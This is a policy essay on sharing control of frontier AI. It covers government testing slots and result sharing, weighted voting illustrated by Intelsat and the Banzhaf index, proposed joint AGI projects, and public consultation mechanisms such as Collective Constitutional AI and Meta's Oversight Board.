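Members could still share what they learn. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. For example, an evaluator could send a successful jailbreak securely to the developer and to government institutions such as the Network's members, but give the public only a general description. Kenya could then learn, without access to the model, about a weakness that the UK had found.

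Common methods matter for this kind of sharing. The Canadian institute describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range within which its score on similar questions probably lies, is 74% to 89%. If another country's institute reports 87 correct answers out of 100 for a second model, the difference may be due to chance, and ministers who see only the two scores could easily restrict the wrong model.

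### Twenty governments and five testing slots

Suppose a leader has a new model that is unusually good at breaking into the control software of water systems. Twenty governments ask to test it in the month before release, but the leader can support only five testing teams. The 20 are the home government, seven of its allies and 12 non-allies. Six have an institute that could run the test: the home government, four allies and one non-ally. Six of the 20 depend heavily on the software at risk: one of the allies with an institute, the non-ally with an institute, and four non-allies without one.

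| Rule | Who tests | Capable teams | How many of the six exposed governments test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government only | The home government | 1 | 0 |
| Allies by treaty | The home government and four allies | 5 | 1 |
| Pooled testing | One joint institute, on behalf of all 20 | 1 | 0, but all six see the results |
| Exposure to the risk | Five of the six exposed governments | 2 | 5 |
| Tiers by vetting | The home government, three allies and one outsider | 5 | 2 |

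The simplest rule is to let only the home government test the model, and a leader would probably prefer it. It gives the fewest outsiders access, and the government doing the testing could act on a bad result. But four slots go unused, and 19 governments, including the six that most need to know, learn only what the home government decides to tell them.

A treaty among allies would fill all five slots with capable teams and would be harder to cancel at short notice than a company's invitation. However, countries usually become allies for military reasons, which have little to do with whose water supply is at risk, and five of the six exposed governments would be outside the treaty.

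Under pooled testing, the 20 governments would share one institute. If it cost as much as UK AISI, roughly $80 million a year, an equal split would be $4 million each, far less than a serious national institute would cost. The governments would have to agree on who runs it and how they vote. The main technical weakness is that a single team may miss faults that other teams would catch. If each team has a 40% chance of finding a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one of five independent teams finds it is 92%. That chance would be lower if the teams used the same methods. A joint institute should therefore leave some slots for others to check its work.

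Allocating slots by exposure gives them to the governments with the most to lose, but in the example, three of the five have nobody who can run the test and would need to borrow a team. Governments would also argue about how to measure exposure. A threshold of 100 million people, like the estimate Anthropic gave for most of its partners, would exclude a country of 10 million that could lose its whole water supply. Counting the share of the population at risk would favour the smallest states. Every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate, and to support its claim it would have to identify its weakest systems to a foreign company or government, which it might not want to do.

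If access is tiered by vetting, each government gets as much access as it can show it would handle safely. In the example, one ally's institute fails the security check, which leaves exactly five teams. The remaining governments might get a version with safeguards, or a written summary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for all users of AI, with registration, identity checks and usage records becoming stricter as models become more capable. At the highest tier, only vetted organisations would get access, and the host could log their use and revoke their access.

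Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide who belongs in which tier. Developers could decide quickly, but nobody would check their decisions. Regulators would have more authority but would be slow and use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international body setting common criteria. Where one developer leads, independent vetting would stop it from rejecting applicants it disliked, but its home country's institute should not vet foreign governments. Vetting also favours rich countries, which can afford secure buildings and trained staff. The vetting body could reduce this bias by publishing its requirements and helping poorer applicants meet them.

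Since no single rule does well on both competence and need, a better arrangement would allocate the testing slots by competence, send the results to all 20 governments, and give more help with defence to the more exposed governments. The home government would take one slot, since few leading developers could refuse it. Three would go to vetted institutes, at least one of them from outside the alliance. A joint team would use the fifth to test on behalf of governments without an institute, starting with the water systems of the four most exposed.

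### The security objection and shared results

The most serious objection to admitting more governments is that each one makes a leak more likely, especially since foreign testers may work for or alongside an intelligence service. A rough calculation partly supports this objection. It assumes that the teams are independent and that each has a 2% chance of causing a serious leak, as well as its 40% chance of finding a dangerous fault.

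| Teams with access | Chance that at least one finds the fault | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 5 | 92% | 10% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 33% |

Going from one team to five more than doubles the chance of finding the fault, while going from five to 20 raises it by only about eight percentage points and more than triples the chance of a leak. The 2% is an assumption, and testing on the leader's own machines should lower it. But the pattern would hold for many plausible numbers, which is a reason to give a few good teams access and share their results with everyone, rather than give everyone access.

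Sharing results has its own weaknesses, because a government that did not take part has to trust the one that did, and the home government may prefer to keep quiet. CAISI's silence since the summer shows the risk of relying on voluntary publication. The access agreement should therefore require every tester to send its findings to all 20 governments and the developer at the same time. At least two institutes from different countries should sign the main conclusions, and if they disagree, they should share both views.

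Results can also help an attacker. If 20 governments received a report naming vulnerable water-control software, a leak from any one of them would be dangerous. One possible answer is to vary the level of detail, as in the Canadian scheme. The company that makes the software and the six exposed governments would get the technical findings immediately. The other 14 would learn how serious the risk was and when to expect a fix, and would get the remaining findings once the fix was available.

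Shared results cover only what the testers thought to test. The Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Swahili. Governments without direct access should be able to submit sealed test questions for a vetted institute to run on the model. They would get the model's answers without needing an account. The institute would have to screen the questions first, since a hostile state could otherwise use the service to obtain a working attack.

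Testers might also withhold the software flaws that a model finds. An institute could pass some of them to its country's spies instead of to the people who can repair them. The agreement should require testers to report every flaw to the software's maintainers within a fixed number of days. If the testing happens on the leader's machines, the leader could check compliance against the logs of what the model found. It may have no such logs if the testing happens in a classified facility run by the home government, so that government would need to accept another check, such as a security-cleared inspector from an allied institute.

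## Dividing votes and vetoes between the leader and its partners

Governments that share test results may learn that a leader's model is dangerous and still have no say over its release. A vote would give them a say, but how much depends on the rule for passing a decision and on how the other members vote. A partner with a tenth of the votes might be able to block any decision, or might never affect the outcome.

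### Shares of votes and power over outcomes

Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to what they pay or how much they use. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds. A cap limits how many votes one member may cast, however large its stake. A member has a veto if it can stop a decision alone, either because the rules grant it that power or because the others cannot reach the threshold without it.

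Suppose three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others. If one large member gains 2 votes from the other, it can pass any decision alone, and the other two members have no power.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures this difference. To compute it, list every possible coalition of members and mark those with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If *s*ᵢ is the number of coalitions to which member *i* is critical, its share of the power is

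*s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

In the first example, each member is critical to two coalitions, so each has a third of the power. In the second, the member with 51 votes has all of it.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but real members vote with their allies, so the index is a poor predictor of who will win a particular dispute. It is more useful for checking whether the votes offered in a draft agreement could ever change an outcome.

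### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

The best-documented case of a technological leader sharing votes is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global communications satellite system. In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in this technology and could have built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why it did not. The government wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve those countries.

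In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up a global satellite communications system with other nations. The President appointed three of its 15 directors. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough and negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964.

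Comsat held the American votes and managed the system. The other members got satellite service, a return on their investment, and free use of inventions that came directly from the contracts. They could also expect a share of the manufacturing work if their companies' bids were competitive.

Each member's votes depended on its expected telephone traffic. The annex to the 1964 agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives Comsat 61.0% of the votes, 15 European members a combined 30.5%, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. Forethought instead puts the American share at 60.1%.

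With 61 percent of the votes, Comsat could win any routine decision alone, because these needed only a majority of the votes cast. For 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant a total of at least 73.5 percent. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions.

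### What the 1964 votes were worth

If Europe voted as a bloc, Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 69.5% of the votes, short of the 73.5% needed for an important decision. Comsat and Europe together had 91.5%. Every winning coalition therefore had to include both Comsat and Europe, and the other three members' votes never changed the result. Europe had half as many votes as Comsat but the same power to block a decision.

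After 60 days, Comsat and the three small members together had exactly the 69.5% they needed where the lower margin applied. If all three sided with Comsat, Europe could delay a budget or a launch for two months but could not block it. Any one of the three could restore Europe's veto by siding with Europe instead.

If Europe had split into Britain (8.4%), France (6.1%), West Germany (6.1%) and everyone else (9.9%), with each part voting separately, Comsat could have got the 12.5 points it needed in many ways. Britain and France together had 14.5. France and West Germany had 12.2, so adding even Japan's 2 points would have been enough. The table gives each member's share of power over an important decision.

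| Member | Share of votes | Power if Europe votes as a bloc | Power if Europe votes as a bloc, after 60 days | Power if Europe splits into four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat | 61.0% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 53.2% |
| Europe, in total | 30.5% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Canada | 3.75% | 0% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Australia | 2.75% | 0% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Japan | 2.0% | 0% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

In the last column, Canada's share of the votes is a percentage point higher than Australia's, but Canada has no more power. Japan has almost three-quarters of Australia's votes but only a third of its power, because two votes are often slightly too few to complete a coalition.

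The table understates how much Comsat gained from a European split. If every partner decided its vote by coin toss, Comsat's support would be enough to pass an important decision half the time if Europe voted as a bloc, and 79% of the time if its countries voted separately. A group of weaker governments negotiating with an AI leader should therefore agree on how they will vote together before they argue about their individual shares.

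They should also check whether a threshold that protects a partner at signing will still protect it after new members join. Under the 1964 agreement, newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. Comsat would still have had a majority, with 50.6%. But once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three small members could together supply the 12.5 points Comsat needed to pass an important decision without any European votes.

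### What the 40% cap changed

The members had agreed in 1964 to negotiate permanent arrangements later, and everyone expected these to favour the United States less. The permanent agreement, which dates from 1971 and took effect in 1973, bars any member of the board of governors from casting more than 40% of the votes. The other governors share any excess equally (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, 1981).

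Sharing the leader's excess votes equally helps small members most. If Comsat had still been entitled to 61% on a board of 20, the other 19 governors would each have received about 1.1 percentage points. That would have increased the voting share of a member with 2% by more than half, but of one with 8.4% by only about an eighth.

A substantive decision could now pass in two ways. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three of the governors could approve it, whatever their share of the votes. The second route ended Comsat's absolute veto. On a board of 20, Comsat could block the first route by itself, because the other members had only 60% of the votes. But it needed three allies to block the second, because any 17 governors could approve a decision.

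To compare the two agreements, imagine a board with Comsat and 19 equal partners.

| | 1964 rule for important decisions | 1971 rule for decisions of substance |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's votes | 61% | 40% |
| Partners Comsat needs to pass a decision | 7 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
| Can the partners pass a decision without Comsat? | No | Yes, if 17 of them agree |
| Comsat's share of power | 58% | 30% |

Comsat lost about a third of its votes and nearly half its power. It lost even more power over routine matters, which it had previously decided alone. The 1971 agreement also created an assembly of governments and a meeting of members. Each government had one vote in the assembly and each member had one vote in the meeting, but the board kept most control over daily business.

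The cap came only after Intelsat's system was working. Intelsat had launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited region by 1969, so the United States had already made the early choices it cared about most. Forethought describes this as trading long-term influence for speed and short-term control. An AI leader might accept the same trade, but its partners would take a bigger risk than Intelsat's partners did, because early decisions about a very powerful system could be impossible to reverse.

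### Proposals for a joint AI project

Several researchers have proposed that governments develop the most advanced AI together. The proposals differ greatly in how far they specify who would decide.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What weaker members would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style project | The United States on most matters, and a double supermajority on major ones | Shares, votes, part of the computing equipment |
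| US-led allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | Access, a share of the benefits, the right to raise concerns or leave |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states, with no voting formula | Scientific results and a share of economic gains |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | A public-private partnership, with no voting formula | Access to suitable AI systems, training and infrastructure |

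The most detailed voting rule comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

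The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would get votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into a model and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

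The vote test gives newer members some influence. If all nine founders agreed, they would have 67% of the votes, which is barely enough. If one of the eight smaller founders dissented, and all eight held equal stakes, the remaining founders would have about 65% and would need some support from newer members. The founder test requires the United States to win over at least five of its eight original partners, so any four of them could block a major decision.

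The two-thirds vote test could become useless if companies bought all the shares on offer. Those shares carry no votes, so the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and would pass the test alone. A treaty would need to specify whether the test requires two-thirds of all shares or only of voting shares.

The founder test would still work. If that test alone decided the outcome, the United States would have about 25% of the power on the Banzhaf index and each of the other eight would have about 9%, even though each of those eight would hold less than 2% of the shares. A rule that counts members rather than shares on a short list of vital decisions gives a small partner far more power than a few extra percentage points of weighted votes.

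In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers several voting systems for a public-private project between the United States and its allies, but expects the US government to accept none of them. Unanimity could cause gridlock, and the United States could lose a majority vote. He thinks the US government would more likely make decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners. Allies and companies could negotiate terms before joining, object during the project, and withdraw if they were unhappy.

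The right to leave gives a partner the most influence while the project still needs what that partner supplies. A country that provides chip-making machines, for example, has influence until the machines are installed. Belfield cites the precedent of Britain and Canada, which contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, but had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. Partners who accept consultation instead of votes should therefore supply money, chips and staff in stages.

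The Multinational AGI Consortium would go further than either plan because it would be the only organisation allowed to build advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest that the United States and China might champion it with an initial group of other countries. Signatories would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power outside the consortium. Many countries could join the ban without access to the consortium's most sensitive research, and would still receive its scientific breakthroughs and a share of its economic gains.

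Hausenloy and colleagues say that states otherwise left out of the race could meaningfully influence AI development, but without a voting rule, it is unclear how. A country that gave up its own programme would depend completely on the consortium, so it would need a vote more than a member of a looser partnership would.

The Frontier AI Collaborative described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* would do more to spread access to a leader's AI systems than to govern the leader. It could pool money from governments and development programmes, buy or commission AI systems from the companies, and adapt them to local languages and needs. Members might get access in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The idea is based partly on Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. A bulk buyer has some influence because it can bargain over price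 and terms, but it would have no say over a model the leader kept for itself.

### Seats inside the leading company

If the leader is a company, outsiders could try to influence its board instead of joining a separate project. Two developers already let a body other than their ordinary shareholders choose directors.

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority. At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company's shares after a reorganisation in October 2025, but it had the right to appoint every director.

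When a trust chooses fewer than half of a board's directors, its influence depends on how the other directors vote. For example, a trust might choose two directors, who always vote together, on a five-member board that decides by majority. The pair has half the power on the Banzhaf index if the other three vote independently, but none if those three also vote together. A third seat gives the trust's directors complete control, as long as they agree with one another.

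A trust that can choose directors still doesn't make the company's decisions. If it disagrees with a planned release, it can replace directors or try to persuade them, but the release may happen first. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. At OpenAI, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board in October 2025 also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people ran the company and checked it.

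Neither arrangement gives the weaker parties a vote. Trustees may care about the public, but rival developers, foreign governments and users cannot choose or remove them. A company that wanted to go further could let an outside group, such as several countries' AI institutes, nominate some of the trustees. It could also give the trustees a veto that does not depend on winning a majority of the board, by requiring their consent for a few decisions, including the release of a model that has failed an agreed safety test.

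### Why a leader might sign

A leader that needs nothing from others has little reason to give them votes. Intelsat is some evidence that a leader may still need others. Forethought found that the United States committed itself to an international system without consulting its partners and under no substantial pressure from them. It wanted prestige, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory and to reserve radio frequencies. The commitment was strategic restraint, but it also served immediate American interests.

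Comsat also gave up little control by sharing votes. It kept a majority and a veto, and most decisions turned out to be unanimous. The allies' main gain was that Comsat could not make the most important decisions without support from some of them. An AI leader might similarly accept a rule that stops it from acting entirely alone but refuse one that lets others overrule it.

Whether the leader would accept even that depends on what its partners can withhold. In AI, American companies rely on chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands and on chips from TSMC in Taiwan, so America's allies have more technical leverage than the Europeans had in 1964. Belfield suggests that allies could also threaten to build a joint project without the United States, but doubts that this threat is fully credible because the East Asian allies depend on American defence. Forethought lists harsher threats,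 including bans on AI imports and even attacks on data centres, but admits that many look unlikely today.

The timing of the deal matters more than the number of possible threats. In 1964, Europe and the United States both expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe valued the promise of a later renegotiation and the United States could tolerate it. An AI leader that expected its lead to grow would not want such a deal, so weaker governments should negotiate before anyone has pulled ahead. Forethought advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States, as the Europeans did.

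Comsat was also easier to bind to shared control than an AI company would be. Congress created it for this purpose, so its investors knew it would share control. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic already has shareholders who invested on different terms. Its government could require or pay it to take part in a joint project, but a treaty between governments would not by itself give foreign partners a vote on its board.

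### Vetoes and urgent decisions

A veto can cause harm if members need to act quickly, and Belfield's worry about gridlock applies most strongly in such cases. For example, if a partner blocks a new model because it wants more manufacturing contracts, and that model fixes a dangerous flaw in the old one, everybody is less safe while they bargain.

One option is a rule like Intelsat's, which let a large minority delay a decision for 60 days to make its case, but not hold up the project forever. Sixty days would be far too long for AI, since a newer model has often taken the lead by then. A joint AI project might require a higher majority for the first two weeks and a lower one after that. The lower threshold should still require some partners to agree, because otherwise the leader would wait two weeks and then decide alone.

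The rule should also make it easier to stop a model than to release one, since a mistaken pause wastes money and time but a mistaken release of a model's weights is permanent. A small group of members should be able to order a short pause, while releasing weights or deploying a model that has failed a safety test should require a large majority. To prevent abuse, the pause would end after perhaps ten days unless a majority renewed it, and the same members could not order another one over the same complaint.

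Emergency repairs need a separate exception. The project manager could strengthen a safeguard or withdraw a model at once and explain the decision to the members afterwards. Adding new capabilities would still need an ordinary vote.

Someone also has to decide which voting rule applies. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, the chairman of the board decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two-thirds of the governors present, each with one vote, could overrule the decision. An AI project would have similar disputes over whether an updated model was a new one. If the leader made that decision, it could avoid a supermajority vote by calling every release an update.

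### Control that votes do not reach

Formal votes can give a misleading picture of who is in charge. As manager, Comsat prepared Intelsat's budgets, recommended which satellites to build and ran the contracts. The other members could reject proposals but had much less chance to write them, and Comsat had most of the technical knowledge. An AI leader would have the same advantage. If its own staff design the safety tests and summarise the results, they may effectively settle a decision before its partners vote on it.

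The 1964 agreement addressed part of this problem. According to the UK Treaty Series text, Comsat had to give any representative the information they needed to do their job, and members could inspect its accounts. Comsat needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000. The committee could choose technicians nominated by members to help assess designs. Under the permanent agreement, management moved from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

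An AI agreement could copy these terms fairly directly. Partners would choose some of the evaluators, get their reports before each major vote, and have the right to add their own proposals to the agenda. A joint staff could take over the safety tests first, since that would be easier than taking over model training. Small partners would need to pool their experts as well as their votes, because a country with only one official on the board will struggle to question the work of a large engineering staff.

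The formula for dividing votes can also favour the leader. Intelsat's formula counted some long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, and Forethought notes that this raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. If an AI project based votes on computing power, a leader could gain votes by buying chips it would have bought anyway. Votes based on money paid into the project would be harder to inflate, but they would favour rich members. Whichever measure the members choose, someone other than the leader should calculate each member's share.

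Physical control is the hardest kind to share. A leader that holds the only copy of a model can ignore a vote it loses. Forethought therefore proposes to put half the project's data centres outside the United States, to give every founder access to switches that can shut the centres down, and, if technically feasible, to divide the encrypted weights so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. These measures would make the founders' votes harder to ignore, but the switches would also let a single hostile or careless government shut down a system that hospitals in other countries were using. A shutdown should therefore require at least two founders, unless there is an immediate danger.

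## Consulting people who have no vote

Most people affected by a leading developer's decisions would get no vote under any of these arrangements. Users, outside researchers, smaller companies and many governments could at best expect the leader to consult them, meaning it would ask for their views but keep the right to decide. Consultation is easier to obtain than shared votes because the leader gives up much less control, but it is also easier to fake.

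### Four requirements and how to check them

A consultation can influence a decision only if it happens early enough and the people consulted know enough to say something useful. The leading developer should then have to answer them in writing, and somebody should record what changed. Outsiders can check whether each of these four conditions was met.

| Requirement | How to check it | How a leader could get round it |
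|---|---|---|
| It comes before the decision | Compare the closing date for comments with the dates of contracts, training runs and launch announcements | Settle the main question first and ask only about details |
| Those consulted get the relevant information | Compare what they received with the papers the deciding managers used | Send 400 pages two days before the deadline |
| The leader answers in writing | List the main objections and look for a reasoned reply to each by a fixed date | Reply at length to the weakest objections |
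| Someone records what changed | Compare the draft with the final version, and check later whether the leader kept its promises | Count promises as changes |

Suppose the leader plans to let a new model make payments for customers without human approval. Critics consulted a week before launch, after customers have signed contracts, might only improve the wording of a warning. If they were consulted three months earlier, they might persuade the leader to require approval for large payments, but they would need to know how often the model exceeded its instructions in tests. If those results are confidential, an embedded evaluator could confirm that the critics had seen the same figures as the managers.

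A consultation that changes nothing has not necessarily failed, because the leader may have had good reasons for rejecting every suggestion. The written answers let outsiders judge those reasons.

### Comment periods on safety policies

In a comment period, an organisation publishes a draft, accepts written comments until a fixed date and then publishes its final text. American federal agencies must do this for most new regulations, and a court can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored a serious objection. If a developer invites comments on its own safety policy, no court can strike down the policy because the developer ignored an objection.

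The European Union's code of practice for AI developers went through a similar process. Between November 2024 and July 2025, independent experts wrote three drafts and took comments from roughly 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups. Anyone can compare the drafts with the final code to see what changed, but it is much harder to find out whose comments led to the changes or why the drafters rejected other comments.

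Companies more often ask for reactions to a policy they already use. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes how feedback on the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, helped shape a later one. This is reasonable for rules a company revises often, but it would not work for a rule on releasing dangerous models, since a release could happen before the next revision.

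Comment periods also favour people with time and expertise. A trade association can pay for a 50-page comment, while someone a chatbot has misled may never hear about the draft. Developers have tried recruiting a sample of the public instead.

### Asking the public how a model should behave

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked 1,002 American adults to produce a different constitution. The sample represented the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it.

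Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and incomprehensible statements, which left 275. They used voting patterns to sort the participants into two opinion groups and gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus. With two groups, the score is

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

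Only statements scoring above about 0.72 went into the public constitution. Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. If 95% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 support a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.475, so it is left out. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that forms its own group, but does little for a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group object to a statement, perhaps because they belong to the same small religion, the statement still scores 0.81 and passes.

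About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language. The public's model was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions across the spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

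The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles from the public. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but it did not adopt the public constitution as a whole. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that its own staff wrote with feedback from outside experts.

OpenAI began by giving ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways of collecting public views on AI. It also worked on a public assembly in which 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online discussion, according to a transcript from PDIS, a Taiwanese government innovation team.

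OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger test of its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

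OpenAI's researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It has since written in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Scoring OpenAI's consultation

The table scores the 2025 consultation from 0 (not met) to 2 (fully met) on each requirement.

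| Requirement | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 2 | People gave their views before OpenAI settled the changes to the Spec |
| Relevant information | 1 | They saw sample answers, but they did not review the Spec itself or weigh its principles against one another |
| Written answer | 2 | OpenAI published the changes it accepted and explained its main refusals |
| Record of what changed | 1 | OpenAI published the data and promised an updated Spec, but it kept the record itself and did not check the final proposals with participants |

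The total is 6 out of 8. A consultation that fully met three requirements but took place after the decision would also score 6, although it could not have changed anything. The lowest single score is therefore more informative than the total. In this case the lowest score is 1, which both the information and record requirements received.

The missing information mattered because, during the internal review, OpenAI considered whether permissive rules could allow mass manipulation, a risk participants had no reason to think about when they ranked individual answers. OpenAI could have raised the score by explaining that risk to 50 participants and asking whether they still wanted the change. An outside group could have compared the next Spec with the promises.

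All four scores also leave out OpenAI's choice of subject. The company selected the prompts, and it asked how its models should talk rather than whether it should release them. A leading developer could score 8 out of 8 for consulting people about a chatbot's tone without consulting anyone about its most dangerous system.

### Expert councils and citizen juries

A standing council can learn more than a one-off sample, and it can return to a subject when the company breaks a promise. But a council that only advises lasts as long as the company wants it. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and cancelled it just over a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

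Council members can also resign in protest, though they can do this only once. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, voted against a trial of drones armed with them. Axon announced a plan to put such drones in schools anyway, and paused the project only after nine of the board's 12 members publicly resigned.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes that AI companies create stakeholder councils with rotating members, including experts and members of the public. A company could refer its most divisive questions to its council, which might gather views from around the world before making proposals. The council's decisions could be binding or advisory. It might hold a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, but either way it would need to be independent of management.

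The project also suggests evaluation juries for tests with no obvious pass mark. Experts in the relevant fields would score how serious a result was and decide whether it was acceptable. For example, psychologists and social workers could judge a finding that a model had persuaded 8% of lonely users to talk less to their friends. A jury would be most useful if the leader stated the consequence of each score before seeing the verdict.

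The project would also give employees a formal voice through committees that include support staff as well as elite engineers. It concedes that employees may lack the information they need, and may not act in the public interest when they stand to make a lot of money. Its proposed "golden share" would go beyond consultation by letting an outside body veto specified violations of the company's mission.

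### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running example of a dominant company paying for a body that can overrule it. The company, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018 amid public anger over privacy and hate speech, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members are outside experts who hear appeals about whether Meta should remove or restore posts on Facebook, Instagram or Threads.

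The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* distinguishes the Board's decisions on individual posts, which bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, from its recommendations on Meta's general rules, which are not binding but which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days. In September 2026 the Board ruled that Facebook should remove a fake video of a Scottish politician talking about refugees. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta said it would take the video down. Meta had 60 days to respond to the Board's wider advice on AI fakes.

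The Oversight Board's binding power covers very little of what Meta does. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Most of its potential influence therefore lies in its recommendations. A similar body for a leading AI developer might have the power to restore a banned researcher's account but only to advise on whether to release a model.

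Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust and cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a decision. The Board has its own leadership, and members serve fixed terms. By May 2026 it had received more than $280 million, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). But the trust needs new money every few years, so Meta can still let the funding run out. In May 2026 Meta agreed to fund the Board through 2028, though it had transferred only half of its smaller 2026 contribution while the two sides discussed the Board's future.

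The Board tracks what happens to its recommendations and asks Meta for proof. Oversight Board (2025) gives the position on 18 August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
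| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

These add up to 315, although the Board gives a total of 317. Published information shows that Meta has fully or partly implemented 107 recommendations, or 34%, up from 75 recommendations a year earlier (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board's five-year report says Meta has "implemented 75%" of the recommendations, and Social Media Today repeats that figure, but the table supports a figure near 75% only if work in progress and unproven claims are also counted.

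Some of the changes affected many people. Meta began labeling AI-generated images and videos, and it stopped automatically removing many posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") to refer to people it had designated as dangerous. The Board measured a 19.5% rise in the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views.

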